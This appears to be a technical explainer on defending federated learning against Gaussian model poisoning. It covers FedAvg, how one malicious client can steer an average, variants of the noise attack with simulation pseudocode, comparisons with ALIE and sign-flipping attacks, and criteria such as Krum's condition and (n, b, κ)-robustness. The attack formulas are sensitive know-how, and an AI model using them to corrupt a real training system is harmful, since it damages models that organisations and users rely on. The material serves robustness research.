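# Robust aggregation against Gaussian model poisoning in federated learning

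## Federated learning and why one malicious client can ruin an average

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only a proposed change to the model. A central server coordinates the training without seeing the raw data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

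*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-silo learning, in which some 2 to 100 organisations train a model together, from cross-device learning, in which the clients are phones or other small devices and may number in the billions. Google's Gboard keyboard uses cross-device learning. A typical cross-device system selects 50 to 5,000 devices to send updates in each round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds to train a model.

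### One round of FedAvg

A model is a list of d numbers, called parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with 1,663,370 of them. xₜ denotes the model at the start of round t.

1. The server picks m of the n clients at random. The ratio m/n is the client sampling rate; if m = n, there is full participation.
2. The server sends xₜ to the clients it has picked.
3. Each of them trains its copy by gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its own examples, works out which way to shift the parameters so that the error on that batch falls, shifts them a little, and goes on to the next batch. Each shift is one local step. A client with 600 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 300 local steps.
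4. Client i subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with and sends the difference, uᵢ, to the server. This vector of d numbers is the client update.
5. The server turns the m updates into a single change and adds that change to xₜ. The function it uses for this is the aggregation rule.

In FedAvg the aggregation rule is a weighted mean:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₘuₘ

Here pᵢ is client i's share of the training examples held by all the clients in the round. If they all hold the same number, every weight pᵢ is 1/m. McMahan and colleagues had clients send back whole models, while Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, use updates, as here. The two versions agree because the weights add up to one, so averaging the models xₜ + uᵢ gives xₜ plus the average of the uᵢ.

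McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit recognisers gave a bad model when they had started from different random parameters, but when both had started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg gives all clients in a round the same starting point. It also needs much less communication than ordinary training would in a federated system. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training reached 86% after 197,500 steps, each of which would have required a round of messages.

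Averaging also reduces the variance of the update. Suppose that honest updates scatter independently around their mean g with total variance s². The sum of m updates has variance ms², and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m², which leaves s²/m. The average of ten honest updates therefore has a tenth of the variance of a single update. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) makes the stronger claim that averaging is optimal as long as no participant misbehaves.

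### Data that differ between clients

That calculation assumes independence for convenience. If someone shuffled all the examples and dealt them to the clients at random, each client would hold a fair sample of the whole, and the data would be independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients usually draw their examples from different distributions, which makes the data non-IID. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs receipts. The updates of honest clients lie further apart when the data are non-IID.

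Researchers usually simulate non-IID client data by splitting a public dataset unevenly. McMahan and colleagues sorted the MNIST handwritten digits by label, cut them into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had examples of only two digits. With ten clients per round, a small network needed 664 rounds to reach 97% accuracy on this split, compared with 87 on an IID split.

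The Dirichlet method gives finer control over how much clients' data differ. A Dirichlet distribution produces random shares that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's mix of classes from such a distribution, centred on the mix in the whole dataset. A parameter α sets how much the clients' mixes differ from it, ranging from a single class per client as α approaches zero to the same mix for all clients at very large α.

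A short calculation gives a feel for the scale. With ten equally common classes, the share of any one class in a client's data has mean 0.1 and variance 0.09/(α + 1), so the mean of its square is 0.01 + 0.09/(α + 1). Adding this up over the ten classes gives the chance that two random images from the same client show the same class:

0.1 + 0.9/(α + 1)

That is 11% for α = 100 and 70% for α = 0.5.

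However, not all papers define α the same way. *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images* (2026) also sets α to 0.5, but describes the distribution with one parameter for each class. Ten parameters of 0.5 add up to 5, and substituting 5 for α in the formula gives only 25%. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) instead divides the examples of each class among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. A smaller α means a more uneven split under every method, but the same α can produce quite different splits under different methods.

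Uneven data across clients can lower accuracy even without an attacker. In the most skewed settings Hsu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, plain FedAvg reached 30.1% accuracy. They raised this to 76.9% by having the server carry over part of its earlier changes from round to round. Uneven data also complicate defence, because an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data.

### Malicious clients and their aims

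A malicious client may send the server any vector. The literature also calls such a client Byzantine, after an older problem in distributed computing about generals who cannot trust one another's messages. The term also covers accidents. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data among the causes, along with attackers. Of the n clients, b are malicious, so the malicious fraction is b/n. The fraction among the m clients in a particular round can be higher or lower.

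An attacker may register fake clients or break into real ones. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and lets the client train on them as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update directly, which allows more freedom because the update need not be one that any set of examples would produce. The server cannot check the examples or confirm that an update came from training on them. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that the server cannot see a client's data or even how much data the client has.

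Attacks also differ in their aim. Untargeted poisoning lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs, while targeted poisoning changes its answers only on a few chosen inputs. The best-known form of targeted poisoning is a backdoor. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but otherwise works normally. The two aims can overlap, since an attack on a feature that every test image has would lower accuracy everywhere.

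Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or attacks that lower a model's accuracy are worse. *CARVY-FL* (2026) treats backdoors as the more serious threat, arguing that a fall in accuracy is easy to notice and leaves time to retrain. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that operators can notice a fall only if they know what accuracy to expect. If a model could have reached 85% and an attack holds it at 80%, the operator may well assume 80% is the best the data allow. Both points seem right for attacks of different strength, since a collapse in accuracy is obvious but a loss of a few points may never be noticed.

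The subject here is untargeted poisoning. One example is the Gaussian attack, in which malicious clients send random noise. It is model poisoning because the noise goes straight into the update. In *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) class it among the simple early attacks that require the attacker to know very little.

### One client can set the average to anything

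How much damage can a single malicious client do to a mean? Blanchard and colleagues settled the question with a lemma, which they prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), another version of the same work. It applies to every aggregation rule that is a fixed linear combination of the updates,

A(u₁, …, uₘ) = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₘuₘ,

where none of the weights λᵢ is zero. The plain mean is the case in which every λᵢ is 1/m. The weights of FedAvg qualify too, because they depend on the amounts of data and not on the content of the updates.

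Let client m be malicious, let it know the other updates and the weights, and let v be any vector it likes. It sends

uₘ = (v − λ₁u₁ − … − λₘ₋₁uₘ₋₁) / λₘ.

The server multiplies this by λₘ, which leaves v minus the weighted sum of the honest updates. When the server adds the weighted honest updates, they cancel, and the result is exactly v. Since the malicious client can choose any v, it can move the model anywhere in every round it takes part in, and so can prevent training from converging.

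Suppose five clients each send the server a one-number update. Four are honest and send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which add up to 4.0 and average 1.0. The fifth client is malicious and wants the mean of all five updates to be −2. The five numbers must then add up to −10, so it sends −14, and the server computes (4.0 − 14)/5 = −2. The model moves twice as far as the honest average would have moved it, in the opposite direction.

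Adding more honest clients does not remove the problem. If 999 honest clients all send 1.0, one attacker can still produce the same mean of −2 by sending −2,999, because averaging does not limit the values clients can send.

The attacker doesn't need to know every other update exactly, because an error in the guessed sum of the honest updates shifts the mean by only that error divided by m. If the fifth client guesses that the honest updates add up to 4.4 when they actually add up to 4, it sends −14.4 and gets a mean of −2.08 instead of −2. An attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need a guess. Against plain averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues multiply a harmful update by a huge constant such as 10²⁰.

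The same authors nevertheless dispute the usual conclusion that averaging is useless in practice. They argue that an attacker could realistically control the updates of at most about 0.01% of the clients in a large cross-device system. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, model poisoning at that level lowered accuracy under plain averaging from 86.6% to 82.9%, because most rounds included no malicious client. With 50 clients per round, the chance that a round includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

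Their measure of accuracy overstates how well the mean performs, though, because they score each run by the highest accuracy it reaches in any round. A model that trains well and then collapses keeps its good score. They also accept that one selected malicious client is enough to poison the model completely. The lemma therefore holds in any round that such a client joins, and the dispute is about how often that happens.

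### Noise swamps the average without steering it

A client that sends random noise cannot choose the resulting average, so it uses almost none of the freedom that the lemma allows. If the fifth client in the example draws its number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, the server's mean is 0.8 plus a fifth of that draw. The server's mean is then normally distributed around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 20. Although the honest clients all sent positive changes, the probability that the server's mean is positive is only about 52%.

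If a malicious client adds noise with standard deviation σ to each of a model's d parameters, the noise vector has an average squared length of dσ², so when d is large its length is close to σ√d. For the digit recogniser with 1,663,370 parameters, √d is about 1,290. With σ = 0.01 and one malicious client among ten of equal weight, the noise shifts each parameter of the average by only about 0.001, but the whole shift has a length of about 1.3. Its component along the honest clients' update g has a standard deviation of just 0.001, so the noise pushes the model almost perpendicular to g, in a new random direction each round. Whether the honest update still has a useful effect depends on how long g is compared with this shift.

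An attacker can do more damage than random noise with a vector of the same length that points directly opposite g. Noise can still make a plain average useless if σ is large, and averaging does not limit σ.

The server could solve the problem by giving the malicious client a weight of zero, but, as Blanchard and colleagues note, it would first have to identify that client. The lemma covers only rules with weights fixed in advance, so other rules may still work. In the example, the median of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −14 is 1.0, and it stays 1.0 whatever the fifth client sends. A real model is harder to protect because it has millions of parameters, and honest clients with different data send values that vary far more than these four.

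## What a Gaussian attack is and how it is simulated

In a Gaussian attack, malicious clients replace their updates with random numbers from a normal distribution, or add such numbers to them. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) named the attack in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, and the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) credits them with it. In their experiments, 20 machines (n = 20) trained an image classifier together, and 6 of them (b = 6) sent only noise vectors. Each entry of these vectors was drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 200.

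The attackers need no information about the other machines, only the number of parameters, d, which they learn when the server sends out the model. Xie and colleagues therefore count this among the weaker attacks. They also test an "omniscient" attack, in which each malicious machine must know every honest vector because it sends the negative of their sum, multiplied by 10²⁰.

The machines in these experiments sent gradients, which list how fast the error rises as each parameter grows. The server averages the gradients, multiplies the result by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts it from the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 200 in a gradient therefore has the same effect as noise with a standard deviation of 200 times the learning rate in a client update. The learning rate was 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.0005 for CIFAR-10, so the equivalent σ for client updates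 was 20 for the digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10.

### How much noise reaches the mean

A short calculation gives the damage to a plain average (own derivation), assuming full participation, equal weights and independent noise vectors with mean zero.

1. In any one coordinate, each malicious client contributes independent noise with variance σ², so the sum over b of them has variance bσ².
2. Dividing the sum by n leaves a variance of bσ²/n², or a standard deviation of σ√b/n.
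3. Over d coordinates, with d large, the noise in the mean therefore has a length close to σ√(bd)/n.

For n = 20, b = 6 and σ = 200, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 200 × √6/20, or about 24.5, per coordinate. If the model has a million parameters, this noise has a length of about 24,500.

At the learning rate used for the digits, each round moves every parameter randomly by about 2.45. Most weights in a small trained network are well below 1, so a single round is enough to overwhelm them. On CIFAR-10, the random movement is only about 0.012 per round. Independent steps accumulate with the square root of their number, so over that experiment's 4,000 rounds they would add up to about 0.77 per parameter if nothing counteracted them.

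The factor √b comes from geometry. *Byzantine-Robust and Privacy-Preserving Framework for FedML* (2021) notes that independent Gaussian vectors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equal in length. By Pythagoras, the sum of b such vectors is only about √b times as long as one of them, so doubling the number of attackers increases the total noise by about 41%.

Extra honest clients also help more against a Gaussian attack than against an attacker who deliberately chooses a vector. With 600 malicious clients among 2,000, the malicious fraction is still 30%, but the noise per coordinate falls from 24.5 to 2.45.

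How large does σ have to be to matter? If the malicious clients replace their updates, the honest clients contribute (n − b)/n times their average, which is 0.7g when b = 6 and n = 20. The noise is as long as this honest part when

σ = (n − b)‖g‖/√(bd),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. For a million parameters that is 0.0057‖g‖. If g has length 1, a standard deviation of 200 is about 35,000 times as large as this. Such noise ruins an average, but it also makes the malicious vectors enormously longer than the honest ones.

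### Replacing an update and adding noise to it

Later papers use the name "Gaussian attack" for several different procedures. In the simplest, the malicious client discards its update and sends Gaussian noise instead. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026), malicious clients send a new vector drawn from N(0, I) in every iteration, so its entries are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) gives the general form N(0, σ²I), where the experimenter chooses σ, and *RSA* (2018) sets σ to 10,000.

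Other malicious clients train normally, then add noise to the result before sending it. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (2022) calls this an additive Gaussian noise attack. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) tests both replacing the result with noise, which it calls the "random attack", and adding noise to it, which it calls the "noise attack", using the same distribution for both. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) also adds noise, but with a mean above zero. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) uses replacement and tries several means and standard deviations.

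| Source | What the malicious client sends | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Noise in place of a gradient | 0 | 200 |
| *RSA* | Noise in place of its message | 0 | 10,000 |
| *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* | Noise in place of a gradient | 0 or −10⁸ | 0.1, 1 or 200 |
| *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* | Noise in place of a gradient, or a gradient plus noise | 0 | 0.5 |
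| Li and colleagues | An update plus noise | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Gaucher and colleagues | Noise in place of a gradient | 0 | 1 |

Replacement and addition put the same noise into the mean, but replacement removes the malicious clients' honest updates from the average, while addition keeps them. This difference hardly matters at σ = 200. As σ approaches zero, an additive attacker becomes an honest client, while a replacing attacker sends a vector of zeros, which shortens the average update by the fraction of clients that are malicious. A crashed client can have the same effect, because the server in Blanchard and colleagues' model treats a missing vector as zero.

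Some versions match the noise to existing values. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) describes noise with the same distribution as the attacker's own local model before the attack. This keeps the noise at a plausible scale, and the attacker needs only its own model to produce it.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) defines the Gaussian attack as a draw from a normal distribution fitted to the other clients' updates, and classes it as a white-box attack, which requires inside knowledge. This definition is nearly the opposite of the original idea. The harm such a draw would do is also unclear, because it depends on how the attacker fits the distribution. If the attacker fits a separate mean and variance for each parameter, the result will look much like an honest update and should do little damage. If the attacker fits one mean and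 one variance to all the entries together, the vector will have about the same length as an honest update but a mostly random direction.

### Why a non-zero mean changes the attack

Li and colleagues set both the mean and the variance of the noise to 0.1. Even this small mean gives every malicious client's noise a component in the same direction. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The calculation for two independent noise vectors whose entries have mean μ and variance σ² is as follows (own derivation).

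1. The product of two matching entries has an average of μ², so the dot product of the two vectors is about dμ².
2. The square of one entry has an average of μ² + σ², so each vector has a squared length of about d(μ² + σ²).
3. The cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, which gives about μ²/(μ² + σ²).

For μ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.1, the similarity is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09. With a mean of zero, it would be about 0, with random variation of typically only 0.001 for a million parameters. The figure of 0.09 applies to the noise alone, and the similarity between the vectors that clients send can differ because they also contain the clients' honest updates.

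The common component affects the average more than 0.09 suggests. It adds bμ/n to every coordinate of the mean, which is 0.03 for 6 malicious clients among 20. The random remainder has a standard deviation of σ√b/n, or about 0.039. The common part grows with b and the random part only with √b, so the two are equal at 10 attackers and the common part is larger above that. Adding clients does not shrink the common part if the malicious fraction stays fixed.

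The difference grows over time because the push has the same direction in every round. If nothing counteracted it, 100 rounds would shift each parameter by 3, while the random part would accumulate to only about 0.39. In practice, the honest updates counteract the push as the error grows, but they have to do so in every round.

If the mean of a Gaussian attack is large enough, its randomness becomes negligible. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* tries a mean of −10⁸ and a standard deviation of 200, so all attackers send practically the same vector. This is close to the "same value" attack in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, where the attacker sets every parameter to a single constant such as 100 or 300.

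### Noise on full models and shared noise

In some systems, clients send their whole model instead of an update. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) studies a network without a server, in which participants exchange models with their neighbours. Malicious participants send models whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100.

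FedAvg gives the same result whether honest clients send models or updates, but the choice changes the effect of a Gaussian attack. If a malicious client sends a noise vector z as its model, this is equivalent to sending the update z − xₜ to a server that holds the model xₜ. Every malicious client's update then contains the same term, −xₜ, which pulls all the weights towards zero. With 6 such clients among 20, a plain average removes 30% of every weight in each round and also adds noise (own derivation).

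The noise hides this pull when σ is 100, but the pull is substantial when the noise has the same scale as the model, as in the version that copies the local model's distribution. If the weights average about zero, xₜ and z then have about the same length, and two malicious updates z − xₜ have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. Zero-mean noise on models can therefore produce a more coordinated attack than non-zero-mean noise on updates.

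The malicious clients could also coordinate by sending the same noise. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, repeat the set-up with 6 attackers among 20 machines and specify that the random vectors are independent. If all 6 sent one shared vector instead, the noise would not partly cancel, and its standard deviation in the mean would rise from 24.5 to bσ/n = 60 per coordinate. The distance between the malicious vectors would also be zero, which could affect any rule that trusts updates because they are close together.

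A programmer can produce shared noise by accident, for example by drawing the noise once outside the loop over clients or by starting every simulated client from the same random seed. Resetting the seed each round would also repeat the same noise throughout training. Some attacks, such as Min-Max and Min-Sum, share a vector on purpose. These two choose a harmful vector that stays within certain distances of the honest ones, and *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* explains that all malicious clients send the same vector to do more damage.

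### A simulation step by step

Researchers normally run all the clients on their own computers. Li and colleagues write an attack as a change to the step of the ordinary training loop in which a client produces its update. The following pseudocode does the same for both replacement and addition. N(μ, σ²) is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and A is the aggregation rule.

```
choose b of the n clients; call this set B
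x = starting model

for each round:
    choose m of the n clients at random; call this set S

    for each client i in S:
        if i is not in B:
            u[i] = train(x, data[i]) - x
        else:
            e = d new independent draws from N(μ, σ²)
            if the attack replaces updates:
                u[i] = e
            if the attack adds noise:
                u[i] = train(x, data[i]) - x + e

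    x = x + A(all u[i] for i in S, tolerance setting k)
    measure the accuracy of x on separate test data
```

Each round has exactly b malicious updates under full participation. Otherwise the number varies, while k usually stays fixed.

Two simulations described as a "Gaussian attack with 30% malicious clients" can produce noise that differs by several orders of magnitude. To reproduce or compare results, a reader needs the following settings.

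- **The clients:** n, b and m, and whether the same clients stay malicious throughout. The definition that Xie and colleagues use allows the malicious machines to change between rounds. If they stay the same and replace their updates, their data never reach the model. On non-IID data this can lower accuracy even if the server removes all the noise.
- **The noise distribution:** its mean and its standard deviation or variance, clearly labelled. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* gives a standard deviation of 200 in one place and a variance of 200 in another. The latter means a standard deviation of only 14.1. Similarly, if someone mistook Li and colleagues' variance of 0.1 for a standard deviation, the cosine similarity between noise vectors would rise from 0.09 to 0.5.
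- **What the noise changes:** gradients, updates or full models, and whether it replaces them or comes on top. For gradients the learning rate is necessary too.
- **Dependence between draws:** whether each malicious client draws its own noise, and whether it draws again in every round.
- **The model:** its architecture and d. Noise from N(0, I) has a length of about 89 for a simple classifier with 784 pixels as inputs and ten classes, but about 1,000 for a network with a million parameters.
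- **The defence:** the aggregation rule, its tolerance setting k and any other parameters. A rule that knows the exact number of attackers has information that a real operator would usually lack.
- **The data and the score:** how the experimenter splits the data among clients, how many rounds training lasts, and whether the reported accuracy is the final one or the best in any round. Xie and colleagues average ten runs and use the same random seeds for every rule. They count a digit as correct only if the model ranks the right class first, but on CIFAR-10 they accept it among the top three.

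### How other attacks differ from Gaussian noise

The other attacks commonly studied alongside Gaussian noise have a systematic direction. In the formulas below, u is the update the malicious client would have sent if it were honest, ū is the average of the honest updates, and sⱼ is the standard deviation of the honest updates in coordinate j.

- **Sign flipping** sends −cu, with c above zero. *RSA* uses c = 4.
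- **Label flipping** trains on wrong labels. In the version of Li and colleagues, class l becomes L − 1 − l when there are L classes, so a handwritten 3 becomes a 6.
- **ALIE**, short for "A Little Is Enough", sends ūⱼ − zsⱼ in each coordinate j, with z small enough for the shift to stay inside the honest spread.
- **Inner-product manipulation** sends −εū, with ε above zero, to make the aggregated update point away from the honest average.

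Malicious updates of the same length do more damage when they point against the honest update than when they point in random directions (own derivation). Suppose all honest updates equal g and 6 of 20 clients are malicious. If the malicious clients flip the sign with c = 4, the mean is (14g − 24g)/20 = −0.5g, and the model moves backwards. If they instead send independent Gaussian vectors of the same length, 4‖g‖, the honest part of the mean is 0.7g and the noise adds a nearly perpendicular shift of about 0.49‖g‖, so the model still moves mostly in the right direction.

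By Li and colleagues' formula, inner-product manipulation reverses a plain mean only if ε exceeds n/b − 1. With 6 malicious clients (b) among 20 (n), the threshold is 2.33. They test one value below it, ε = 0.5, and one above it, ε = 100. They found that a small ε can still defeat some of the robust rules, even though it cannot reverse a plain mean.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both ALIE and inner-product manipulation as ū + ζa. For ALIE, a contains the negative standard deviations −sⱼ and ζ is 1. For inner-product manipulation, a is −ū and ζ is 1.1, so the malicious clients send −0.1ū. Both attacks require an estimate of the honest average. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), which introduced ALIE, the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviations from the few clients they control.

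ALIE is hard to recognise because, with z = 1, the malicious update lies about as far from the honest average ū as a typical honest update does. That distance is s, since the squares of the sⱼ add up to s². If all 6 attackers send this update, they shift the mean of 20 updates by 6s/20 = 0.3s. If they instead sent independent Gaussian noise around ū at the same distance, they would shift the mean by only s√6/20, or 0.12s (own derivation). Researchers can also tune ALIE to the defence. Gaucher and colleagues search for the most damaging strength of both ALIE and inner-product manipulation, but define the Gaussian attack with a fixed standard deviation of 1.

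Hardware faults are not deliberate, but the errors they cause need not look Gaussian. Xie and colleagues simulate faults by flipping the 22nd, 30th, 31st and 32nd bits in one of the 20 values for each of the first 1,000 parameters. In the usual 32-bit number format, counting from the least significant bit, these flips reverse the sign of a typical small value and multiply its size by roughly 10¹⁹. Such a fault makes a few entries extremely large and leaves most of the vector intact, whereas Gaussian noise disturbs every entry by a similar amount.

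Honest clients may also add Gaussian noise for differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of a computation depends very little on any one person's data. For a single client, the formula can be identical to that of the additive Gaussian attack, but the operator chooses the amount of privacy noise as part of the training method. If all n clients independently add noise with standard deviation τ per parameter, the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of only τ/√n per parameter, but the total variance of the honest updates rises from s² to s² + dτ² (own derivation).

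With τ = 0.01 and a million parameters, privacy noise moves each honest update by a distance of about 10. Averaging 20 updates reduces this noise to about 2.2, but a robust rule has to be applied to the individual updates before they are averaged. If the rule accepts distances of 10 to avoid rejecting honest clients, a malicious client can also move its update that far without being rejected.

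## What it means for an aggregation rule to be robust

In the five-number example, the malicious client could set the mean to any value but could not move the median. Three criteria make this difference precise. The breakdown point is the share of bad inputs needed to push a rule's output arbitrarily far. (α, f)-Byzantine resilience concerns the output's direction, and (n, b, κ)-robustness concerns its distance from the honest average.

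### The breakdown point and the limit of one half

The mean has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one bad input can move it anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of about one half. With 20 inputs, the median is the average of the 10th and 11th in order of size. If nine malicious clients send huge numbers, both of those values still come from honest clients. If a tenth does the same, the 11th value is malicious, and the client that sent it can move the median anywhere.

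A high breakdown point does not guarantee a useful aggregate. A server that ignored every update and always returned zero would never break down, but its model would learn nothing. In the example with nine attackers, the median does not break down, but it is the average of the two largest honest values, which may be far from a typical honest value.

No rule that uses only the updates is robust when half or more of the clients are malicious. Suppose 10 of 20 clients send 0, the other 10 send 1, and one of the two groups is malicious. The server receives the same 20 numbers whichever group is malicious, so it cannot return the honest value in both cases. If the groups send 0 and a million instead, the error grows accordingly. This argument does not apply if the server has other evidence, such as its own trusted data.

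When clients' data differ, training as a whole can fail even if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) assume that the variance between honest clients' gradients is at most G² + B²‖∇‖², where ∇ is their average gradient. G² bounds the variance when ∇ is zero, and B² bounds how fast it can grow with ‖∇‖². They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error for all such problems unless the fraction of malicious clients, b/n, is below 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half for B = 0 and one third for B = 1. With 6 malicious clients among 20, a guarantee is possible only if B² is below 4/3.

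### (α, f)-resilience: the right direction on average

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a criterion that rules out the server that always returns zero. The f in its name is the number of malicious clients, b in the notation used here. The honest vectors are independent draws from one distribution with mean g, the true gradient, and total variance s². A rule with output R is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α from 0° up to but not including 90°, if two conditions hold whatever the malicious clients send:

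1. ⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0, where E[R] is the expected output and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product.
2. For r = 2, 3 and 4, E[‖R‖ʳ] is at most a linear combination of products of the honest vectors' moments, with orders that add up to r.

The first condition makes the output point roughly along g on average, and holds whenever E[R] lies within ‖g‖ sin α of g. The second prevents a rule that is right on average from occasionally producing a very large step. Under further assumptions about the loss function and the learning rate, the two conditions ensure that the gradient converges to zero, so the model settles at a point where small changes no longer reduce the error.

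The definition covers only IID data and is hard to check. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* calls direct verification nearly impossible, because the malicious vectors can be anything. Researchers instead prove that a rule is resilient whenever g is long enough compared with s.

### Krum's condition in numbers

For Krum, a rule that returns the single update closest to its nearest neighbours, Blanchard and colleagues require n > 2b + 2 and ‖g‖ > ηs, where

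η² = 2 × [n − b + (b(n − b − 2) + b²(n − b − 1)) / (n − 2b − 2)].

For n = 20 and b = 6, the arithmetic is as follows.

1. n − b = 14.
2. b(n − b − 2) = 6 × 12 = 72, and b²(n − b − 1) = 36 × 13 = 468, which add up to 540.
3. n − 2b − 2 = 6, and 540/6 = 90.
4. η² = 2 × (14 + 90) = 208, so η is about 14.4.

The true gradient must therefore be more than 14.4 times as long as the typical distance between an honest vector and g. Part of this requirement comes from the method of proof, since the formula still gives √40, or about 6.3, when b = 0 and there are no attackers. In the setting that gives 14.4, formulas proved by Xie and colleagues give 13.1 for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and 3.7 for the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately.

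Krum's condition can require large batches. Suppose the distance between g and the gradient from one random example is typically equal to the length of g. Averaging over a batch divides this distance by the square root of the batch size, so each client needs a batch of more than 208 examples (own derivation). If the distance is ten times as large, each client needs more than 20,800. Clients in McMahan and colleagues' IID split had 600 digit images each, which is enough for the first case but not the second.

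The condition also becomes harder to meet as training succeeds, because g shrinks towards zero while the gradients of individual examples still differ. Any fixed batch size will eventually be too small unless s shrinks along with g. Differences between clients' datasets add to the problem, and larger batches do not remove them. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021), in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent*, identify the need for a low ratio of variance to gradient length as the main weakness of existing defences. Their momentum-based remedy increases the variance but lowers this ratio.

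*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* proves that privacy noise makes the condition impossible for any aggregation rule to satisfy throughout training. It proposes a weaker version that has to hold only while the gradient is longer than some threshold. This version guarantees only that training will bring the gradient's length down to about that threshold.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may still work when the condition does not hold. But the theorem gives no guarantee for much of a typical training run.

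### (n, b, κ)-robustness: staying close to the honest average

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, dropped the assumptions about randomness. A rule A is (n, b, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − b of them,

‖A(u₁, …, uₙ) − ū_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖uᵢ − ū_S‖² over S),

where ū_S is the average of the vectors in S. The server does not know which clients are honest, so the bound has to hold for every possible S. A smaller κ is a stronger promise.

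In the five-number example, the honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 have a variance of 0.005. The malicious −14 moves the mean from 1.0 to −2, a squared error of 9, which is 1,800 times the variance. This ratio grows without limit as the malicious number moves further from the honest values, so no finite κ works for the mean. The median has no error on this S. On sets that include −14, the median has an error, but the variance is also large, and the ratio never exceeds about 0.34 (own derivation).

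Even the best rule cannot bring κ below b/(n − 2b). The proof in *Fixing by Mixing* needs only zeros and ones.

1. Let n − b clients send 0 and b clients send 1. If S is the set of zeros, its variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly 0.
2. Now let S contain all b ones and n − 2b of the zeros. Its average is b/(n − b), so the squared error is b²/(n − b)².
3. The variance of this S is b(n − 2b)/(n − b)². Dividing the squared error by it gives b/(n − 2b).

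If b is at least n/2, the second set can consist entirely of ones. The rule would then have to return both 0 and 1, so no finite κ exists. When b/n is small, the limit is close to b/n, so κ of order b/n is the best possible. With 20 clients, the limit is 6/8 = 0.75 if 6 are malicious and 4.5 if 9 are.

Some well-known rules do not achieve this order. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, ten send 1, and one malicious client also sends 1. The honest values have mean 0 and variance 1, but the median of all the values is 1, so κ is at least 1. The limit for one attacker among 21 clients is only 1/19. Krum and the geometric median also return 1. A trimmed mean, which discards the k largest and k smallest values in each coordinate before averaging, does achieve the best possible order for κ.

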